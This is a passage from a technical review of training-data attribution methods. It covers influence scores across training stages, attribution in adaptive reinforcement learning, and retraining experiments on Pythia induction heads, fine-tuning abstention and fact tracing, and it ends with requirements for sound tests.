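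Lee, Smith and colleagues checked this by retraining the network without the dog example and comparing its losses on the other examples with the original losses at every stage. The differences rose, fell and changed sign much as the Bayesian scores did. The agreement is partly due to tuning, because the published comparison uses the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. However, a separate mathematical derivation for this network gave a similar pattern.

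The researchers also removed the dog example for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs, starting at different times. Removing it around epoch 3,000 raised the network's loss on cats the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 lowered it the most. These two points in training matched extremes in the influence scores. The critical time came earlier for sparrows. The tests added up the loss differences only during the 100 epochs of removal, so they confirm when the example mattered to learning, but not that a brief removal changed the finished model, which had thousands of epochs to recover.

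### What the scores found in language models

For language models, most of the evidence comes from influence scores alone. Lee, Smith and colleagues measured influence between classes of tokens at successive checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. The classes included parts of words, ends of words, opening and closing marks such as brackets, and tokens that complete a pattern from earlier in the text. Predicting tokens of this last class is called induction.

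Influence among induction tokens began to strengthen after about 128 updates, peaked at around 30,000 and then weakened. Other researchers had found a similar rise and decline in the components that perform induction. Opening and closing marks helped each other very early in training, but the two classes soon began to harm each other as the model learned to tell them apart. When the marks were separated by type, opening and closing curly, square and angle brackets came to help their own partners, but parentheses did not.

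Lee, Smith and colleagues also guessed each token's class from the 30 tokens with the most influence on it, and by the end of training they did better than chance for every class. This result and the agreement in timing suggest that the scores reflect something the model is learning. But nobody removed brackets at different stages and retrained, so the reversal between opening and closing marks has been shown only in the scores. For induction, a retraining experiment described in the next section did test the timing, by changing the weight of induction tokens at different times.

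Changes of sign also affect methods that follow a whole training run. If an example helps at one stage and hinders at another, its unrolled scores may sum to nearly zero. That sum can be the correct first-order estimate of the example's effect on the final model, but it does not show that the example mattered at both stages. A developer who wants to schedule data needs the separate effects, as with attribution windows during skill acquisition.

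### When the model's behaviour selects its later data

In all these experiments the order of the data was fixed in advance, so leaving out one example did not change which examples came next. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives rewards and trains on the results. Each update changes how it acts, and therefore what data it collects.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proposes defining attribution in this case for a single interaction at one point in the run. Everything up to and including that interaction stays as it was. The learner then updates on it with a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1, collects all its later data afresh and continues training. The target is the change in the final output, averaged over the ways the rest of the run could go. With ε = −1, the interaction still happened but the learner did not learn from it.

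Let c be one possible continuation of the run, Q(c) its probability and F(c) the final output after training on it. Both Q and F depend on ε. The average output is Σ Q(c)F(c), and the product rule gives its derivative:

Σ Q(c)F′(c) + Σ Q′(c)F(c), over all continuations c

The first sum measures how the changed learner would have responded to the same later data. Rege calls this replay, but "fixed-log effect" avoids confusion with the REPLAY algorithm. The second sum accounts for changes in the later data. It is zero when the learner cannot affect its data, which leaves the ordinary trajectory-specific effect, averaged over possible continuations. It is also zero if every continuation leads to the same output.

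Even complete information about fixed logs is not enough, in general, to recover the extra term. Rege proves this with a two-round example. After the first round, the learner's state is ε, which is 0 in the original run. In the second round, the environment returns a 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^{−γε}) and a 0 otherwise, and this number is the final output. Here γ is a property of the environment that is hidden from the learner. In the original run, the probability is 0.5 whatever γ is. On any fixed log, the output is the recorded number, so changing the first update has no effect. But the true derivative is γ/4. Environments with γ = 4 and γ = −4 therefore produce identical data and fixed-log results, but their true influence scores are 1 and −1.

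The first-order approximation can fail here too. When γ = 4, suppressing the first update lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.018. Extrapolating linearly from the derivative gives −0.5, which is impossible for a probability.

### Recovering the effect from logged data

Rege proves that logged data is enough when the learner influences its future data only by choosing actions. Given the same history and actions, the situations it meets and the rewards it receives must have the same probabilities as before. A continuation's new probability is then its old probability multiplied by a ratio for each later action:

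new Q(c) = old Q(c) × Π (new probability of the action / old probability of the action)

A researcher also needs to know the learner's update rule and action probabilities, and must be able to calculate the final output from the original data distribution. Any continuation the changed learner could produce must also have been possible in the original run. This condition, called overlap, is needed because the logs don't show what would have followed an action the original learner never tried.

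These conditions concern the distribution of possible runs, but a single log contains only one continuation, so estimating the average would take many logs or further assumptions. If the learner's state also affects situations or rewards in some unknown way, even knowing the original distribution completely is not enough.

### Two actions and one reward

A learner with two actions, A and B, shows how much the fixed-log effect can differ from the true effect. It chooses A with probability p, which starts at 0.25. A reward for A raises the log-odds of choosing A by η/p, and a reward for B lowers them by η/(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. Without a reward, p stays the same. In the first round, η is 0.275, and the learner chooses A and receives a reward, which raises p to 0.5. In the second round, η is 1.5, A always earns a reward, and B earns one 90% of the time. The measured output is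 the final value of p.

Now suppose the learner had not updated after the first round, so that p was still 0.25 at the start of the second.

| Second round | Probability with the first update | Probability without it | Final p with the first update | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| B, reward | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| B, no reward | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

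With the first update, the average final p is 0.523. Suppressing that update but keeping the original probabilities raises the average slightly, to 0.528, because the learner divides each reward by the probability of the action, so a reward for A has a larger effect when A was less likely. If the learner chooses again without the update, the average falls to 0.296 because the learner chooses A only half as often. The first reward made the learner much more likely to prefer A, though on a fixed log it seems to have made A slightly less likely.

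The derivative that includes changes to future data predicts a fall of 0.226, and the actual fall is 0.227, so the linear approximation is accurate in this case. The fixed-log derivative also has the right sign for the effect it measures, but it holds the logged data fixed and therefore omits the reward's effect on later data, which is part of what the reward did.

This reversal requires a large learning rate. Rege proves that for a learner of this kind, the gap between the two derivatives shrinks in proportion to η² if the learning rate is small enough and p stays away from 0 and 1. An update's direct effect is usually proportional to η, so halving the learning rate makes the fixed-log answer relatively more accurate. But the bound on this gap also grows with the number of remaining rounds, so in a long run, a small learning rate is weaker evidence that the fixed-log answer is accurate.

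A compromise between these two counterfactuals is to let the changed learner affect data collection for the next L rounds, then return to the original probabilities while training continues to the end. This gives the average fixed-log effect when L = 0 and the full effect when L equals the number of remaining rounds. Rege shows that the error is the sum of the omitted rounds' contributions. A round contributes little if the change in the learner has faded by then or hardly affects the data, or if the possible outcomes lead to similar results.

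### Local scores in online reinforcement learning

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an early practical method, which scores the records a learner collects in one round by their effect on that round's update. The paper uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that alternates between collecting data and training on it while limiting how far each round can change the learner's behaviour. The score is a gradient product, so it leaves out later training and data collection.

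Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the score over several rounds. Their estimate carries a change in the parameters forward through each update, as in ordinary unrolling, and adds a term for the data that the changed learner would collect. They found that whether a record appears to help or harm can depend on how far ahead one looks. In a simulated landing task, two records seemed harmful over a short horizon but helped over a longer one. Local scores also tended to overvalue records from late in an episode.

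To test the extra term, Liu and colleagues removed subsets of records from PPO runs for two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They repeated the training 32 times for each of 100 subsets, letting the changed learner collect new data each time. In a third task, a grid-crossing problem called FrozenLake, they removed single records and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs. The table gives the LDS for the robots and the linear correlation for FrozenLake.

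| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient products | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Later updates only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Later updates and changed data | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

For the robots, accounting for later updates improved the predictions, but the term for changed data added almost nothing, and even the best predictions were weak. These runs lasted only two rounds, so the changed learner had one chance to collect different data. On FrozenLake the extra term seemed to help, but results varied enough between seeds that the improvement is uncertain. The learning rate there was 50 times higher than for the robots, which fits Rege's finding that small steps narrow the gap.

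Liu and colleagues then filtered training records using the score that takes less compute, calculated without changed data. Their method runs PPO for up to five rounds, scores the records and discards some of the most harmful. It then returns to the model as it was before those rounds and retrains it on the remaining records. Across six tasks, the method needed an average of 42.8% fewer rounds of data collection to match standard training, though it took more time overall on two of them. It also reduced toxicity in GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, more than three times as fast as standard training did.

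A fixed-log score does not account for how the data would change as the learner changes. This is a smaller drawback here because, within each group of rounds, the filter retrains on stored records instead of collecting new ones. Looking more than about five rounds ahead gave no further benefit, and the longest horizons sometimes made the selection slightly worse, because the stored data no longer matched what the retrained learner would have done.

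## Large data interventions in language-model training

Most of the retraining tests described so far removed random subsets, in which the effects of helpful and harmful examples partly cancel. A developer who wants to change a behaviour would instead rank the data by influence and delete, copy or rewrite the highest-ranked examples. First-order estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate for a change that large, but retraining can show whether changing those examples affects the behaviour more than changing randomly chosen ones.

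### Induction heads in Pythia models

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ran such an experiment during pretraining. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who developed SPELL.) They used the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters, and looked for the training data that build an induction head. An induction head is an attention component that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of B the next time A appears.

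Induction heads form abruptly. In the 14M model, most of the change happens between updates 1,200 and 2,000. Chen and colleagues scored every training sample in a window around this transition, 0.8 to 1.2 million samples per model. They replaced the test loss with a measure of how much the head itself raises the score of the token it should copy, using random sequences that repeat. They restricted the gradients and the approximate Hessian to the head's own parameters, so the scores leave out effects that reach the head through other parts of the model.

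They then retrained each model after changing the top-scoring samples, about a tenth of those in the window. They deleted samples by setting their gradients to zero and duplicated them by inserting extra copies at a chosen update. The 14M model received 100,000 copies after update 900, enough to fill about 98 batches.

Chen and colleagues found that deleting the influential samples delayed or weakened the head's emergence in all four models, while duplicating them brought it forward. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. The pattern was the same for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. But the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the influential samples had been deleted or duplicated.

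### A faster rate with the same endpoint

Data can have a large effect during training and almost none at the end, as a simple growth curve shows. Suppose a head's strength follows an S-shaped curve from 0.01 towards 1, growing at first by about 1% per update, and that deleting some data reduces this growth rate by a tenth.

| Updates | Strength with all data | Strength after deletion | Difference |
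|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.110 | 0.087 | −0.022 |
| 500 | 0.600 | 0.476 | −0.124 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.988 | −0.008 |
| 1,500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.0001 |

Deleting the data had a large effect on the strength measured at update 500 but almost none on the strength measured at update 1,500. An influence score for the strength at update 1,500 would also be close to zero. Chen and colleagues computed their scores inside the window, so the scores identify data that change the speed of learning. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same data to determine the final level.

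Two further tests on the 14M model support this reading. In the first, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples in updates 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. These worked too, and their effect differed from that of random replacements by more than three standard errors. In the second, they masked a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the head still grew noticeably stronger, so no small set of samples was indispensable. Chen and colleagues conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation, and that influential samples speed this up.

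The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX source and encoded data, so a simple search for repeated phrases might have worked as well. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a stricter control from samples that had the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and matched the influential samples in source and entropy, a measure of how varied the text is. The influence-selected samples still had the largest effect.

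The effect of duplicating natural samples on the 14M model grew as the number of copies rose from 12,500 to 100,000, and spreading the copies over 500 updates worked better than inserting them all at once. Artificial samples built from the same patterns did better than natural ones up to 50,000 copies but worse at 100,000, perhaps because they came from a limited set of templates. These results support the ranking, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the size of each effect with the size the scores predicted.

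### Changing the weight of fine-tuning data

Results were much less favourable when researchers tried to steer a behaviour during fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 instruction-answer pairs, in the same order, for 500 updates of 128 examples each.

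To score the examples, Luo and colleagues measured the log-probability of a suitable refusal to each of 300 unanswerable questions. They selected 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking. The "helpful" examples had scores predicting that more weight would increase abstention, and the "harmful" ones had scores predicting that it would reduce abstention. They retrained with the selected examples at weight 0 or 2 and compared the results with those for random sets of the same size.

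Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight worked no better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Trying other weights, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead, did not produce a consistent dose–response relationship, in which larger changes have larger effects.

This result gives little support for using the scores to choose which examples to reweight, but it is weaker evidence that the derivative was wrong. Luo and colleagues do not report how large an effect the scores predicted. Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the examples may have a true effect of less than a percentage point, which would be hard to detect with 1,800 evaluation prompts. The response could look inconsistent either because the predicted effect was tiny or because the prediction had the wrong sign.

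### Rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues also kept each selected instruction and replaced its answer with either one of 80 general refusals, to encourage abstention, or one of 20 statements of willingness to comply, to discourage it. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training with refusals.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
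|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influence-selected examples increased abstention more than rewriting random ones in every model, and rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. Rewriting the answers to encourage compliance reduced abstention. Part of the increase in abstention came from refusing too often. In OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68–71%.

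The effects also changed during training. Rewriting the helpful examples often caused a large early shift that then faded, while the effect of rewriting the harmful ones tended to build up more slowly. A test at a single checkpoint could therefore have found a larger effect for either group, depending on the checkpoint.

Selection added less in some safety tests. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of dangerous requests. On one set of harmful prompts, the model's safety score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 when they rewrote examples selected as helpful to encourage compliance, and to 0.35 when they rewrote random ones. Selection mattered more on the HarmBench prompts, where the score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with selected examples and to 0.63 with random ones. Much of the effect can therefore come from the new answers, regardless of which examples receive them.

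### Why rewriting does not test the derivative

The first-order prediction for the effect of rewriting an example is the new version's score minus the old one's. Luo and colleagues ranked the examples by the old version's score alone. Suppose a helpful example has a score of 0.2, a random one 0 and a harmful one −0.2, and that a refusal would have a score of 0.5 with any of the three instructions. The predicted effects of rewriting them as refusals are then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so rewriting a random example should have a larger effect than rewriting a helpful one.

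The opposite happened in all four models, so the new answers must have had more effect when attached to the selected instructions. This is plausible because many of those instructions concerned unanswerable questions. Refusing to answer such a question teaches the model when to abstain, while giving the same refusal to a recipe request teaches it little about that. The ranking seems to have found relevant instructions even though it did not reliably predict the effect of reweighting their original answers. In a comparison on OLMo2-1B, ranking by the absolute value of the score also selected effective examples to rewrite.

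Luo and colleagues calculated scores for the refusals using the model trained on the original data. The scores rose after rewriting, and those of the harmful examples changed from negative to positive. To test the first-order estimate, a researcher would have to compare the predicted differences with the measured effects of rewriting, preferably while moving weight gradually from the old answer to the new one. Without that comparison, a successful rewrite shows that the chosen instructions are useful places to intervene, which is a different and perhaps more practical result.

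### Other comparisons with random data

Selecting the examples with the highest influence scores can be worse than selecting at random. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 training examples were chosen from a pool containing GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Dolly (general instructions). The highest-scoring examples were all mathematics problems with prompts of similar length. Training on them gave the lowest training loss of any method, but the model solved only 26.3% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 38.9% after training on random examples.

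The scores were still useful when the selection was stratified to cover different parts of the pool. Stratified selection beat both random controls on every seed and on both mathematics tests. Heo and colleagues found a similar reversal when they accounted for redundancy among selected examples. In both cases, selecting only the top-scoring examples wasted useful information in the individual scores.

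*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* also gives a rare measurement of training noise. Retraining on an identical selection moved the GSM8K result by up to 8.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.25 points. At that noise level, a researcher would need about nine independent runs of each of two methods for a true 4-point difference between them to equal two standard errors.

Deletion has worked well for tracing facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing benchmark, by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining with eight seeds and measuring the drop in factual accuracy. At the largest deletion size, accuracy fell by 30% with a standard influence method and by 8% with TRAK, Park and colleagues' method. Changing the loss used to compute the gradients raised TRAK's figure to 40%. The influence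 method reached 46% with the same change and a focus on each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. The paper mainly compares these methods with keyword search and other attribution methods, so it is stronger evidence that some rankings beat others than that all of them beat chance.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that filtering out noisy comparisons with influence scores improved reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. This task, like finding mislabelled images, suits influence scores.

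Sindlinger and colleagues first removed all the data they could find with a known property, then checked whether influence scores identified that data. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences showing a particular grammatical pattern. One pattern involved words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Removing sentences with this pattern reduced accuracy on 100 test pairs from 86% to 54%.

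Using the best influence method for each of the four grammatical patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues found that between 30% and 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. They ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were also relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. A keyword search did better than influence on one pattern, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which it found every time.

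The scores were less successful at finding facts. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Sindlinger and colleagues tested only facts that a model trained on all the data knew and a model trained without the relevant sentences did not. But some of those differences may have been due to chance. For the Wikipedia model, filtering lost 261 of 3,221 facts, but accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 103 facts, so the filtered model must have gained about 158 others. Removing a name such as "Warsaw" can help with questions about other capitals, but noise could also account for many of the changes, because each condition had only one run and the two used different data orders.

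### Why the results disagree

Redundancy explains some of the weak effects. The small loss of factual accuracy after filtering suggests that models could often answer from other clues. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example that does not involve influence methods. A model trained on all 62,562 reasoning examples scored 69.5, as did one trained on the quarter with the clearest structure, while one trained on a random quarter scored 69.0. If most subsets are nearly interchangeable, even selecting examples by a perfect ranking can improve results only slightly.

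Redundancy can also make the ranking worse. Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of correct documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. The share recovered by the standard influence method fell from 70% to 45%.

Their change of loss addresses one possible cause. A language model's ordinary loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct token. Yu and colleagues replaced this with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients are related by

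ordinary gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

When p is 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. A document that taught the model a fact can therefore have a score near zero once the model knows the fact well. The earlier two-parameter example had the same problem. The log-odds score is not the derivative with respect to the data weight, because training still uses the ordinary loss. Deleting the documents it ranked highest nevertheless did more damage, which suggests that the exact derivative is not always the best guide to a large deletion.

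**Approximate curvature** explains less of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used EK-FAC, a common approximation that treats the Hessian layer by layer, but only Chen and colleagues found clear effects from deletion and duplication. Sindlinger and colleagues found that a related approximation beat plain gradient similarity on all four grammatical patterns, so curvature matters. However, Yu and colleagues greatly improved their results by changing the gradients while still estimating curvature from the ordinary loss. A better Hessian alone would probably not have removed the disagreement.

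Run length does not separate the successes from the failures either. The fine-tuning runs lasted 500 updates, while the Pythia windows covered 800 to 1,200. The stage of training at which the researchers calculated the scores may matter more. Chen and colleagues used checkpoints from the period when the head was forming. Luo and colleagues used the classical formula for a finished solution, which can misjudge examples whose effects depend on when the model saw them. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches on the same intervention.

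**The measured output** is another likely cause. Chen and colleagues scored how much a head contributed to copying, then tested a closely related property of that head. The selected data had less effect when they scored only whether the head attended to the right place, and not what it copied. Luo and colleagues scored the probability of particular refusals but tested whether a judge model classified the response as an abstention. A model can become more likely to produce a particular refusal without abstaining more often.

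The choice of which output to measure can change how examples are ranked, even without approximation error. Li and colleagues calculated the exact effect of one gradient step on several outputs of a logistic regression. Ranking examples by their effect on the loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the raw score for the correct answer. The mathematics-selection experiment showed a similar problem in practice, because the selected data gave the lowest training loss but the worst test accuracy.

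More than one of these explanations can be true. The Pythia and abstention experiments differ in training stage, model size, amount of data changed and measured output, so comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test must change only the chosen data and include enough runs to distinguish a wrong prediction from a small effect. The experiments suggest six requirements for such a test.

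1. **Restore the optimiser state.** A run that continues from a checkpoint needs the optimiser's running averages and its place in the learning-rate schedule, as well as the model parameters. If a researcher resets Adam's averages to zero, almost every parameter moves by the full learning rate at the next update, however small its gradient. Starting every run from the beginning avoids this problem.

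2. **Fix the data order.** Setting an example's weight to zero leaves all the other examples in their original batches. Deleting it from the file moves later examples forward and can shorten the run. Copies also need recorded positions, since Chen and colleagues found that their timing changed the effect.

3. **Use matched random controls.** Each control should change the same number of examples in the same way and at the same point in training. A uniformly random set tests whether the ranking beats chance. A set matched for length, source and obvious patterns tests whether it beats a simpler rule. Several random sets are better than one.

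4. **Test several doses in both directions.** Small changes in weight test the derivative, while larger ones show where extrapolation fails. Opposite doses are especially useful because subtracting one result from the other cancels the second-order error:

 slope ≈ (output at weight 1 + u − output at weight 1 − u) / 2u

In a dataset of nine 0s and one 1, deleting the 1 changes the mean by 0.100, while the influence score of the 1 is 0.090. Computing the mean with the 1 given weight 0 and then weight 2 yields a slope of (0.182 − 0)/2 = 0.091, which is much closer to the score.

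5. **Repeat with several seeds.** Within each comparison, the original and changed runs should share a seed and data order. Repeating the whole comparison with other seeds then shows whether the effect is typical.

6. **Measure along the run and at the end.** This separates a change in learning speed from a lasting change. The measurements should include the output used to calculate the scores as well as the behaviour of interest, so that a poor choice of output does not look like a failed derivative.

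The table shows how far four of the studies met these requirements.

| Requirement | Chen and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Yu and colleagues, fact deletion | Sindlinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser state | Exact for runs from scratch; unclear for those continued from released checkpoints | Every run restarted fine-tuning | Retrained after each deletion | Every run started from scratch |
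| Data order | Pythia's original order | Same order in every run | Results averaged over seeds | Different orders with and without the data |
| Random controls | Yes, including a closely matched set | Yes, several sets | Main comparison with keyword search | Main comparison with the full dataset |
| Doses | Deletion and duplication; four duplication sizes in the 14M model | Several weights in both directions; three set sizes | Several sizes, deletion only | Complete removal only |
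| Seeds | Pythia's original seeds for retraining | One data order | Eight | One |
| Measurements | Along the run | Along the run and at the end | After retraining | After training, for several dataset sizes |

Chen and colleagues also repeated the ranking with different random seeds and found similar top samples, but this does not show how much the retrained models would vary. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* used random controls and repeated training, but it tested data selection rather than a range of weights. Lee and colleagues used three seeds and random deletions of the same size when they deleted whole families of arithmetic data, but they chose the data by type instead of by score.

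Luo and colleagues came closest to a full dose–response test, but their main gap was that they did not repeat training with different seeds. Doing so, and reporting the predicted size of each effect, would help show whether their reweighting results reflect noise, a poor choice of output or a failure of the derivative.
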